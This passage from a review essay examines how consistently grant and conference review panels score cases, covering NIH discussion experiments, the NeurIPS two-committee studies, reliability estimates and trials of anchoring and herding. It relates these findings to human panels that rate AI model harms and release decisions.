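Pier and colleagues conclude that panels agree less with one another after discussion than before, but the evidence for this is weak. The alpha of 0.23 before discussion covers all 25 applications, while the final scores cover only those that panels discussed. According to a note in the paper, between-panel alpha for the discussed applications was already −0.01 before discussion, so it hardly changed.

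The other piece of evidence is a test on the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. The average gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring panel grew from 0.71 points before discussion to 1.31 after, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. But the 0.71 figure seems to leave out panels that had scored an application too badly to discuss it. For example, the "Molloy" application had preliminary averages of 3.0, 3.0 and 4.3. Leaving out the 4.3 reduces the gap from 1.3 points to zero. If we recalculate the average gap before discussion from every panel's published scores, it is about 1.3 points, the same as afterwards. This comparison is also imperfect, because gaps tend to be wider when more panels are included, but it suggests that discussion left the panels about as far apart as before.

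A 2012 Finnish study supports the same conclusion. As Pier and colleagues describe it, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which judged the same 65 health research applications. Discussion did not improve the reliability of the reviewers' independent scores.

### Talk about what scores mean

The NIH labels each point on its scale with a single adjective, such as "outstanding" or "excellent", and leaves reviewers to decide what the adjectives mean. Pier and colleagues searched their recordings for moments when panel members discussed what the scores meant, which they call score calibration talk. They found 71, lasting about 31 minutes in total. Reviewers explained their own scores in 56 of them, and someone challenged another person's score in the other 15, as in the remark that gave the paper its title.

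A single challenge during discussion could change every assigned reviewer's score. When the three reviewers of the Molloy application all announced a final score of 4, the chair of their panel commented that this was a very high score for an application with such serious problems. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately followed. The reviewers on both this panel and a second one had started from an average of 3.0, and the second panel's final score was 3.0.

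Across the four panels, the number of challenges had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of score changes, compared with 0.11 for the number of times reviewers explained their own scores. Four panels are too few for either figure to be strong evidence, and a panel that starts with more disagreement may produce more challenges and more score changes. The researchers also report that panels disagreed more with each other on applications where their own reviewers had converged more, but this finding is based on 20 data points and the same incomplete "before" scores.

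The explanation is still plausible. If the scale is vague, each panel has to decide what a 4 means, and different panels will decide differently. Pier and colleagues suggest having every panel score a few standard applications as a benchmark. Panels that rate the harmfulness of AI outputs from 1 to 5 could similarly score a shared set of examples before they start. This would at least show the organiser whether the panels were using the scale in the same way.

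### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has tested the consistency of its own decisions on a much larger scale. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two separate committees review about 10% of the submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat in 2021. The organisers picked papers at random, found twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split these reviewers at random into two committees with different chairs. The committees did not know about the experiment.

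| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Contradictory decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Contradictory decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The chance figure assumes that each committee accepts papers at random at its usual rate. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two such committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but they were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. The 2021 result may slightly overstate agreement, because it counts 118 papers as agreements after their authors withdrew them on seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers, compared with about 39% by chance.

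The two committees contradicted each other on 23% of papers, and most of their agreement came from papers that both rejected. Half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. Similarly, if a panel approves most of the models it sees, its overall decisions might look stable even though the choice of which few models to hold back depends heavily on who is on the panel.

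Agreement was even worse for rare labels. The committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only three papers on both lists. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, again with three in common. These figures imply that the committees agreed on whether to flag about 96% of papers, but Cohen's kappa is only about 0.11. Flagging hazards in a model's outputs is more like flagging ethical concerns in a paper than judging its scientific merit, so this result should worry anyone who plans to rely on a single panel to flag hazards.

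Some of the contradictions were less serious than they look. If near misses count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. When the organisers showed the chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened, the chairs described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48% of the answers. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous decision by one panel doesn't guarantee that a second panel would agree.

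NeurIPS also provides a bigger test of discussion than the NIH experiment did. In 2021, author replies and reviewer discussion together made almost no difference to agreement between the two committees. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 when authors first received their reviews and 0.586 after the replies and discussion. The committees may have been less independent than the organisers intended, because some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee had given higher scores.

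The 2014 data show that agreement within one committee can be misleading. If each of two committees averages three severity-corrected scores per paper, the variance estimates of Cortes and Lawrence predict a correlation of 0.75 between the committees' averages. The actual correlation was 0.55, about three standard errors lower. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. A likely reason for the lower correlation is that reviewers of the same paper influenced one another, so the model's estimate of the paper's quality included the opinions they came to share.

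Cortes and Lawrence also looked for evidence of accuracy by checking, seven years later, how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a crude measure of quality, and scores varied less among accepted papers than among all submissions, which alone can hide a real relationship.

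### When all the cases are good

The same problem affects the lowest reliability estimates in grant review. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, who all worked alone and in the role of the reviewer with the closest expertise. The paper estimated that the average of three overall scores had a reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Scores for a proposal's scientific significance would need about 20 reviewers to reach the same reliability.

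Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, with a reliability of roughly 0.3 for three scores. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers simply counted past grants and publications. Different reviewers would easily reach similar counts, but counting isn't necessarily a good way to judge research. Panels judging AI models could do something similar, for instance by rewarding answers with more citations or longer explanations.

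All 48 proposals eventually won funding, although half were early versions that the NIH had turned down. The same is true of the 25 applications in the four-panel experiment. A further analysis by Pier's group, published in 2018, examined 83 ratings of those 25 applications by 43 individual reviewers. It estimated the reliability of the ratings at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Other writers have cited this as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

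Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that a study of successful applications is bound to find low reliability. Reliability is T / (T + E), where T is the variance of true quality and E is the error variance. If T is 34 and E is 66 across all applications, reliability is 0.34. If a researcher keeps only applications of similar quality and T falls to 7, reliability drops to 7 / 73, or about 0.10, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

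The estimate of T can also be zero when the true value is above zero. The usual methods estimate T by comparing how much average scores differ between applications with how much reviewers differ on the same application, and they set the estimate to zero if the differences between applications are too small. This can easily happen with only two or three reviewers per application.

Erosheva and colleagues analysed scores for 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications to another programme, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. But when they kept only about the best-scoring two-thirds of either set, the estimate fell to zero. They had to remove more applications to reach zero when they removed the best instead of the worst, so reviewers seem to have been better at telling weak proposals apart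 than strong ones.

This demonstration probably exaggerates the effect, because it used the same scores to select the best applications and to estimate reliability. Selecting applications by their average scores artificially narrows the spread of those averages. If scores followed a bell curve, the estimated reliability for the top half of applications would be zero, even though the variance in their true quality would still be about 60% of the variance among all applications.

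In the NIH studies, by contrast, a separate set of reviewers had chosen the winners. Again assuming a bell curve, if a funder perfectly picked the top 18% of applications, the share that Erosheva and colleagues give for these studies, one reviewer's reliability among the winners would fall from 0.34 to about 0.10. If the funder instead relied on averages with a reliability of 0.61, one reviewer's reliability would fall only to about 0.21, because the winners would still vary a good deal in quality. The figure from Forscher and colleagues works out at about 0.08, from a sample that included rejected early versions. A narrow range of quality among the winners can therefore explain most of the gap, but only if the NIH had been very good at choosing the best applications.

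The objection does show that grant review scores are not arbitrary, since reviewers can tell bad proposals from good ones. But a reliability of 0.61 is still well short of the usual 0.75, and reviewers do worst at distinguishing very good proposals from good ones, which is what funders need them to do. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for poor applications but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. The objection also applies less to the NeurIPS experiments, because they used a random sample of submissions and half of the accepted papers still changed.

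Erosheva and colleagues reply that reviewers might be better at telling strong proposals apart if this were their only task. The NIH asks them to rate each proposal on a scale that covers all possible applications, and they may concentrate on weeding out the worst. A second stage that used different reviewers, or that asked reviewers to compare strong proposals directly, might separate the strong ones better. The idea is reasonable, but Erosheva and colleagues did not test it.

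A release panel is also likely to face a narrow range, because developers would normally fix or abandon a model that failed badly in internal testing. The developer could then learn little about the panel from a low ICC. Erosheva and colleagues suggest two alternatives that depend less on the mix of cases. One is to report the size of reviewers' errors in points on the scale. The other is to estimate how often a case with a given true score would end up on the wrong side of the threshold. The second would be particularly useful for a release decision. If the limit for harm is 4, the developer could estimate how often the panel would pass a model whose true score is 4.5.

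### The records of working funders

Funders' own records seem to conflict on how closely reviewers agree. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, studied 24,897 proposals to a large European Union programme for research training and fellowships. Three raters scored each proposal alone, then met to agree on a consensus score. The study reports high agreement (ICC = 0.67). A rater's score typically differed from the average of the three by 5.4 points out of 100.

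Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and described disagreement among reviewers as a substantial challenge. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Applications usually received three to five reviews, and the ICC for the average of all an application's reviews ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

The deviations in the European programme were small partly because most scores were close together anyway. Consensus scores averaged 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 11. When most proposals score between 70 and 90, raters will usually give similar scores even if they disagree about which proposals are better. In the Norwegian records, for example, reviewers' scores for the same proposal were closer together at the Foundation Dam than at any of the other funders, yet its ICC was the lowest of the four because its scores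 overall also had the narrowest spread.

The two studies' ICCs are also more similar than they seem. Pina and colleagues don't state whether their 0.67 describes one rater or the average of three but, judging by a rough calculation, it is almost certainly the average. Two raters' scores for the same proposal on the same criterion had a correlation of only 0.29 to 0.37. If all the criteria had equal weight, two raters' total scores would have a correlation of about 0.39, based on the correlations in the paper. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three raters would then have a reliability of 0.66, close to the reported 0.67.

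When comparing studies, it is easy to confuse the reliability of a single rater with that of average ratings. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports ICCs of 0.18 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation as figures for average ratings. Erosheva and colleagues list the same values as single-rater figures and put the averages at 0.48 to 0.68.

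The next table presents the main studies in comparable terms. An asterisk marks a single-reviewer figure calculated from the published average with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Study | Cases | One reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Erosheva and colleagues | NIH, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 (3 reviewers) |
| Pina and colleagues | Marie Curie, full range | 0.40* | 0.67 (3 reviewers) |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021, full range | 0.31* | 0.58 (about 3 reviewers) |
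| Hesselberg and colleagues | Four Norwegian funders, full range | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3.5–4.7 reviewers) |
| Forscher and colleagues | NIH, eventually funded | 0.08* | 0.2 (3 reviewers) |

Except for the study of eventually funded proposals, the results are similar despite the different fields, countries and scales. One reviewer's reliability is usually between 0.2 and 0.4, and a typical panel's average reaches 0.5 to 0.7. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) also reports correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers at large funders, and notes that low agreement among reviewers limits how closely any other method, including an AI judge, can match them. With a reliability of 0.34, even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only 0.58 with one reviewer's scores. A developer that checks an AI judge against a single human should therefore not expect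 a very close match.

The Marie Curie data also raise doubts about scoring many separate criteria. One rater's scores on different criteria had correlations of roughly 0.56 to 0.74, about twice the correlation between two raters' scores on the same criterion. A statistical analysis found a common pattern in each rater's scores, where Pina and colleagues had expected one for each criterion. The raters seem to have formed an overall opinion and then adjusted their scores on every criterion to fit it. A panel that scores a model's answers for accuracy, safety and clarity on one form may have the same problem. Having different people score different criteria, or the same people score them on separate occasions, might solve it.

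The consensus meetings rarely changed scores much. The average score before the meeting correlated at 0.96 with the consensus score, and the two differed by ten points or more for only 1.5% of proposals. Pina and colleagues suggest relying mainly on the average of the independent scores and holding meetings only for the roughly 15% of proposals on which scores differ widely. There was no second panel, so we don't know whether the meetings made scores more repeatable. But the suggestion would save a lot of time for a panel that grades thousands of AI outputs. It would miss cases where all three raters overlooked the same flaw, because their scores would be close, so an organiser should also send a random sample of the undisputed cases to a meeting or a second panel.

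### Choosing and training reviewers

The Norwegian data suggest that replacing or retraining a few harsh or careless reviewers would leave most of the disagreement in place. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each score was from the average for its application, then traced the variation in these distances to its sources. Only 3.1% came from stable differences between reviewers. Another 24.1% came from differences between applications, some of which divided reviewers much more than others. The largest share, 55.2%, reflects how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, together with chance. Most of the rest came from differences between funders, but this share nearly disappeared when one small funder with only 12 reviewers was excluded.

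The 3.1% is a share of the variation in disagreement, not of the variation in scores. Together with the finding that removing all differences in leniency would barely reduce disagreement, it suggests that most of these funders' problem is pattern and occasion noise.

Choosing reviewers for their expertise doesn't seem to increase agreement either. The specialists in the Norwegian data disagreed somewhat more than the other reviewers, and *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found slightly larger differences between pairs with more expertise. Neither study can show whether the experts were more accurate. An AI developer would still want a virologist to assess biological risks, but it should not assume that two virologists will agree. Selecting similar people also does little to increase agreement. Panels whose members were all of one gender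 had only about 2% less disagreement than evenly mixed ones, which is too small a gain to justify losing a variety of perspectives.

There is little evidence that training reviewers helps. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the evidence, which found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers and no clear evidence that any method worked. They also mention a Norwegian funder where the single-reviewer ICC was just 0.29 even after an attempt to improve agreement. Training may still help panels judging AI models, because raters who apply a detailed safety policy may have more to learn than senior scientists judging whether research is promising. An organiser should check whether it helped by measuring agreement before and after training, using new cases and independent scores.

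Hesselberg and colleagues expect more from clearer criteria, worked examples, structured forms and more time for each review, but warn that the gains will probably be small. Their data offer some indirect support, since disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years, possibly because the funders improved how they matched and calibrated reviewers. However, the study was not designed to identify the cause.

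An organiser can tell whether a change has made final decisions more stable only by having separate panels judge the same cases. NeurIPS did this with a random 10% of its papers in 2021, which increased the committee's workload by about 10%. A team that grades AI outputs in bulk could do the same for a similar amount of extra work. Release panels see too few models to learn much from a 10% sample, so a developer would have to convene two panels for the same model, give them the same evidence and keep them apart until both had decided.

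## Studies of influence: whether a lead reviewer's score pulls the panel

Discussion makes the members of a panel agree more with each other, but it doesn't seem to increase agreement between separate panels. This may be because each panel follows the few members who studied the case beforehand. If so, the scores of a panel of 20 might contain little more information than those of its three assigned reviewers, and three different reviewers could have led the panel to a different result.

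In psychology, anchoring is the pull of an earlier number on a later judgment. A lead reviewer who opens with "I gave this a 3" may anchor the other members near 3. But they may also have a good reason to move towards 3, since the lead reviewer has read the file and they have not. Records of real panels show how closely members follow the assigned reviewers, and randomised trials help to show why.

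### The score range at NIH meetings

NIH panels make the assigned reviewers' scores very prominent. As in the four-panel experiment, the assigned reviewers announce their scores before the discussion. They announce them again afterwards, with any changes, and everyone then votes privately. Until 2009, the scale ran from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst) in steps of 0.1. A member could privately vote up to 0.5 points outside the range of the assigned reviewers' announced scores. To go further, the member had to make a statement to the panel, in case the discussion had missed an important fact or difference of opinion.

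Under this rule, if the assigned reviewers announced 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8, the others could privately give any score from 1.0 to 2.3. That 1.3-point range was wide, since only 0.3 points separated an application at about the 12th percentile from one at about the 25th.

Martin, Kopstein and Janice (2010), in *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications*, examined how closely the final votes followed the preliminary scores. They selected 61 standing panels at random from one review round and analysed 1,395 applications discussed by these panels. The average preliminary score correlated at 0.78 with the panel's final score. The final score fell within the range of the preliminary scores for 80.2% of applications, was worse than every preliminary score for 12.5% and was better than every one for 7.3%.

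A panel of independent readers would produce similar figures, so these figures do not show that the assigned reviewers decide the result. Suppose every member read the full application and scored it without hearing anyone else. If each of the three assigned reviewers is equally likely to score above or below the panel's average, all three will be on the same side of it one time in four. The average will therefore fall inside their range about 75% of the time.

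The correlation would be high even if the reviewers had no influence on the panel. Erosheva and colleagues estimated a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34 for NIH applications. At that reliability, the average score of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of 25 others. The expected correlation should be lower for this sample, because the panels did not discuss the weaker half of applications. It would be about 0.6 if reliability among the discussed applications was only 0.2. The observed 0.78 is therefore consistent with some influence, but it doesn't show that the influence was strong.

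Martin and colleagues conclude that discussion had an important practical effect on 13.3% of applications. They counted an application if its final score was 1.75 or better and differed by at least 0.15 from its preliminary average. This count leaves out applications that started with a competitive score and lost it, and includes changes that would not have affected funding.

Of the applications with a preliminary average between 1.46 and 1.60, near the likely funding line, only 37% had a final score in the same band, while 34% did better and 29% did worse. Some of this movement would have happened without any discussion, because an average of 20 or more people's scores usually differs from an average of three. The panels did not vote before the discussion, so nobody can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of averaging more scores.

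All of these panels met face to face. Martin and colleagues left out the special panels, some of which met online, so their data do not show whether members follow the assigned reviewers more or less when they meet remotely. Only one of the four panels in the experiment by Pier and colleagues met by video, which is too few to settle the question.

### A ranking on the screen

Panel members at the Swedish Research Council see each application's average preliminary score throughout the meeting. *Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet* ("Academic judgments under uncertainty"; Roumbanis, 2015) reports on ten of the council's science and engineering panels, which Roumbanis and two colleagues observed for two days each. Three members had scored each application beforehand on a seven-point scale. The council's software ranked the applications by average score, and a large screen showed all the applicants'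 names and scores.

The panel kept returning to this ranking during discussion. Chairs often reminded members that time was short, and disagreements tended to end in silence. Roumbanis concludes that the ranking acted as a collective anchor that limited how far the panel could move as it sought consensus, and also suggests that much of what earlier researchers attributed to chance in peer review is anchoring.

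This reading of the meetings is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Roumbanis thought of anchoring only after the meetings, when rereading the notes, and describes the aim as interpretation rather than measurement or proof. The study had no comparison panels without a ranking, and members may have left the ranking alone because they thought it was about right. The link with chance is also incomplete, because if a panel sticks closely to its starting average, luck enters when the organiser picks the three people who produce that average, and anchoring would only stop the discussion from correcting it.

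### The effect of the previous case

A panel's judgment can also depend on the case it has just finished. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* analysed 588 decisions on research projects at a large professional service firm. A panel of five senior managers decided on the proposals one at a time, in the order they appeared in a booklet. The panel's secretary grouped the proposals by practice area and put them in an essentially random order within each area, so a project's quality should have been unrelated to the decision on the one before it.

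After funding a project, the panel awarded the next one about 23% less of the money requested. Late in a meeting, the reduction was about 55%. The paper's preferred explanation is a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people who have just seen a good project expect the next one to be worse. A shrinking budget is a less likely cause, because the firm usually struggled to spend its research money and the effect had faded by the third decision.

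The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's correlations imply a raw difference of only about six percentage points in the share of money awarded, while the 23% comes from a model that adjusts for the panel's usual generosity, the size of the project and many other features. The study also covers only one panel at one firm.

On the firm's panel, one manager, the introducer, presented each project and started the discussion, a role close to that of a lead reviewer. The sequence effect was larger when the introducer had a heavy workload. It was also larger when the introducer knew more about the subject than the other members did, although the evidence for this was weak. Both results fit the idea that one person's bias can spread to the whole panel. However, introducers were not assigned at random. They normally presented projects from their own practice areas, so other differences between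 those areas could explain the results.

People who grade hundreds of AI answers in a row may have the same problem. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* recommends giving each evaluator a different random order and collecting independent judgments before the meeting, though it did not test this remedy. Each person's scores would still show the effect, but it would fall on different answers for different people, so much of it would average out.

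### Anchoring and justified deference

Suppose that a panel is scoring a model's potential for harm out of 10. A member who has read only a summary thinks it is a 3. The lead reviewer, who has spent a week testing the model, says 7. If their errors are independent and they have no other information, the member's best estimate is an average of the two scores, with each one weighted by the inverse of its error variance:

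best estimate = (own score / own variance + lead's score / lead's variance) / (1 / own variance + 1 / lead's variance)

If the member's error variance is 3 and the lead reviewer's is 1, this comes to (3/3 + 7/1) / (1/3 + 1), or 6, so the member should move three-quarters of the way to the lead reviewer's score. A member who was anchored on the 7 might also give a 6, so we can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

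Even when members are right to defer to the lead reviewer, their deference can make the panel's average less accurate, because the lead reviewer's error then enters everyone's score. Suppose that nine members with an error variance of 3 join a lead reviewer with an error variance of 1. If all ten score independently, the error variance of their average is 0.28. If each of the nine first moves three-quarters of the way to the lead reviewer's score, their individual scores become more accurate, but the error variance of the panel's average rises to 0.62. The organiser can avoid this by collecting every member's score before the lead reviewer gives a number. Hearing the lead reviewer's evidence before scoring, however, may reduce members' own errors.

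### Trials with invented scores

Researchers can separate anchoring from deference to real expertise by inventing the number they show reviewers, so that it contains no information about the case. Teplitskiy and colleagues did this with 277 reviewers, all faculty or research staff at US medical schools, who were judging 47 applications for small research prizes. The reviewers first scored each application alone, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Most of them then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, that supposedly came from other reviewers, and could change their own. The range was entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's score. The researchers chose the direction at random, except when the reviewer's score was near one end of the scale.

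Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews. In 30 control reviews, where they could also make changes but saw no other scores, nobody changed anything. Almost all the changes were by a single point. It made no difference whether the invented reviewers came from the reviewer's own discipline or another, although people from another discipline are more likely to know something the reviewer doesn't.

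Teplitskiy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the reviewers changed their scores too much or too little. The middle of the invented range was on average 2.75 points away from the reviewer's own score. The average shift works out at about half a point, counting the reviews with no change. Under the formula above, a reviewer who had heard from just one equally accurate colleague should have moved halfway, or nearly 1.4 points. Reviewers who believed the invented scores therefore gave them too little weight, if anything. This agrees with much other research, in which people give too little weight to others' opinions. Reviewers may also have been wary because the scores came without reasons.

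High-status reviewers changed their scores less often. The researchers measured status by the h-index, which is high for scientists who have published many widely cited papers. In their fullest model, a reviewer with an h-index of 60 was about six percentage points less likely to change a score than one with an h-index of 20, although this result was only marginally significant. Women changed their scores about 12 percentage points more often than men.

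Neither difference seems to reflect the quality of the reviews. Reviewers with a higher h-index spent slightly less time on each review, and their scores were no closer to the average of the other reviewers' initial scores. Women's and men's scores were also about equally close to that average. If a panel's members behave like these reviewers, its result will move towards the initial scores of people who rarely change their minds, whether or not those people are more accurate.

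Small changes in scores can still affect which applications rank highest. The rankings of the 47 applications before and after the changes had a correlation of 0.89, but the top few changed considerably. The invented disagreement was larger and more uniform than a real panel would usually produce, so this result probably overstates the problem. To protect the applicants, the organisers used only the original scores to award the prizes.

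Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, added a second experiment, in which 92 reviewers judged 50 proposals for awards of up to $50,000. In both experiments, seeing harsher scores lowered reviewers' own scores by more points than seeing more generous scores raised them. In the second, reviewers also explained their decisions in writing. Those who had seen harsher scores tended to look for further weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores more often wrote about their confidence in their first judgment.

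A panel that shares its scores may therefore end up harsher than its members were individually. This could be acceptable when the panel is looking for hazards and can check any it finds. It would be a serious problem in a comparison of two models if only one model's graders had seen each other's scores.

### A trial of who speaks first

*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first person to speak has too much influence. The trial covered 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to start the online discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order.

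Not everyone complied, but the requests made a large difference to who went first.

| | Positive reviewer asked to start | Negative reviewer asked to start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most positive reviewer started | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer started | 15% | 59% |
| Average initial score of the person who started (1–6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the average score of all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
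| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The conference accepted slightly fewer papers in the first group, whereas it would have accepted more if panels followed the first speaker. The difference was not significant (p = 0.104), and the 95% confidence interval allows for an increase of at most about one percentage point. Because the requests changed the opening speaker on only about 44% of papers, the real effect of a positive opening could be a little larger, perhaps two points. This is strong evidence against a large effect of speaking order at this conference.

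Reviewers still influenced one another. The standard deviation of a paper's scores started at about 1.1 points and fell by about 0.2 during the discussion, with nearly the same drop in both groups. The reviewers who started the discussion moved their scores towards the initial average, and the other reviewers moved theirs far enough in the opposite direction to leave the overall average unchanged.

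### A trial of the reviewer's own first score

A reviewer's own preliminary score could also act as an anchor, in which case recording scores before a meeting might make members resist good arguments. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, gave 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students, a fake paper to review. The paper's main result was in an animated graph. For half of the participants, the graph was frozen on its first frame, where the result looked much weaker. After these participants had submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working graph and invited them to revise. Blaming the fault gave them no reason to penalise the paper's supposed authors for a mistake.

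| Average score | Overall (1–10) | Evaluation of results (1–4) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First score, with frozen graph | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Revised score, with working graph | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Control group, with working graph from the start | 6.04 | 2.35 |

The researchers found no significant evidence that reviewers anchored on their first scores, either in the evaluation of results or in the overall score (p = 0.61 for both). Anchoring would have kept the revised scores below those of the control group. The revised scores for the evaluation of results matched the control group's, and the revised overall scores closed about three-quarters of the gap.

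But the overall score is weak evidence. A random control score had a 0.59 chance of being higher than a random first score, counting a tie as half, so the frozen graph had made only a modest difference. For the revised scores, this chance was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.61). The interval includes 0.59, so the overall scores alone can't rule out that the reviewers failed to adjust at all. The evaluation scores do rule this out, but they still allow for some anchoring. In an exploratory comparison, reviewers with low confidence seemed to stay closer to their first score, but there were only 13 of them in each group.

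The trial suggests that asking for preliminary scores does not stop reviewers from responding to clear new evidence. It is a weaker guide to how they respond to new arguments in a meeting, where the evidence is often ambiguous and members who change position must do so in front of colleagues.

### Laboratory experiments on anchors and first proposals

Laboratory studies usually find stronger effects. Roumbanis describes an experiment by Englich and Mussweiler in which experienced judges read about identical crimes. The judges' sentences differed by up to eight months depending on whether the prosecutor had demanded 12 or 34 months in prison. A prosecutor's demand might contain some information about the case, but in other experiments even random numbers have shifted people's estimates.

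Stelmakh and colleagues summarise three studies of "first advocacy", the influence of the first person in a group to propose a definite answer. McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel found in 1987 that the first proposal predicted a group's decision better than the opinions its members had given privately beforehand. A 1991 study found that the effect of a first proposal also depended on the status of the person who made it. In 1992, Weisband assigned the first speaker partly at random and found that first speakers had more influence if they made their proposal after a general discussion, when they had some idea of what the others thought but nobody had suggested a specific answer.

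The first two results do not show that the proposal caused the decision, since a person who senses what the group wants may be the first to suggest it. Weisband's study is better evidence. It suggests that a chair who invites open discussion before anyone has committed to a score may give a lot of power to whoever names a number first.

Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Roumbanis cites a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues in which participants who had learned about the effect in advance still showed it. Organisers would probably reduce anchoring more by changing what panel members see and when.

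### Why the results differ

The trials gave different results partly because they changed different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues told reviewers something new, that several other people all disagreed with them. At ICML, the reviewers could already read one another's reviews, so the person who spoke first revealed little new. Liu and colleagues changed the evidence and left out other people's opinions. All the results are consistent with the idea that reviewers respond to strong new evidence and to learning that others disagree, but are little affected by who opens a discussion if they already know what everyone thinks.

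The settings also differed from a typical panel meeting. Reviewers in the trials with invented scores worked alone. The ICML reviewers exchanged messages over several days or weeks, and were anonymous to one another but not to their chair. At an NIH meeting, members sit in the same room, know one another's reputations and may have only a few minutes to decide. Time pressure and status could both increase the influence of an early score.

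The three sets of trials show that reviewers can resist a first speaker when they have read the case and recorded a score before any influence begins. The biggest gap is that the trials did not test reviewers who had not done this. Most members of an NIH panel have not studied the application in full, and a lead reviewer would sway these members most easily. The laboratory groups are closer to this situation in some ways, but their members were not specialists judging a long technical file.

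An AI developer could fill this gap fairly cheaply with panels that grade model outputs. It could randomly assign half of the panels to hear the lead reviewer's evidence and score before voting, and the other half to hear only the evidence until every member had voted. If the lead reviewer's score influences the panel, final scores should be closer to it in the first group. By using cases with trusted answers, the developer could also learn whether following the lead reviewer made the panels more accurate.

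### Voting order at the US Food and Drug Administration

Panel members can also influence one another while they vote. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to advise on its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Like a panel advising on the release of an AI model, these committees read the developer's test results, question its staff and vote on whether the product is safe enough.

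Until July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes as they went. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* describes how the committees changed to a show of hands in August 2007 and to electronic voting a few months later. Under the electronic system, members all vote at once, the chair announces the total, and each member then reveals and explains their vote in public. In its guidance on the change, the FDA cited economic research on herding. In models of herding, late voters may ignore their own information and copy earlier voters because they assume those voters know something they don't. A long run of identical votes can then reflect only what the first few people knew.

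*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* used transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016 to compare votes before and after members switched from voting in turn to voting at the same time. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the switch and 26% after it. The paper argues that most of this drop came from the discussions before the vote, although one would also expect a drop if some late voters had been copying earlier ones. Members had more reason to ask for their colleagues' views after the switch because they could no longer learn them by waiting to vote.

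The transcripts offer some support for this. To measure how widely each discussion ranged, the researchers used software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculated how far apart the words in the transcript were. After the change, discussions ranged more widely, and members shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to one another. When the researchers accounted for the range of the discussion, the voting system's effect on unanimity was less than half as large and no longer significant.

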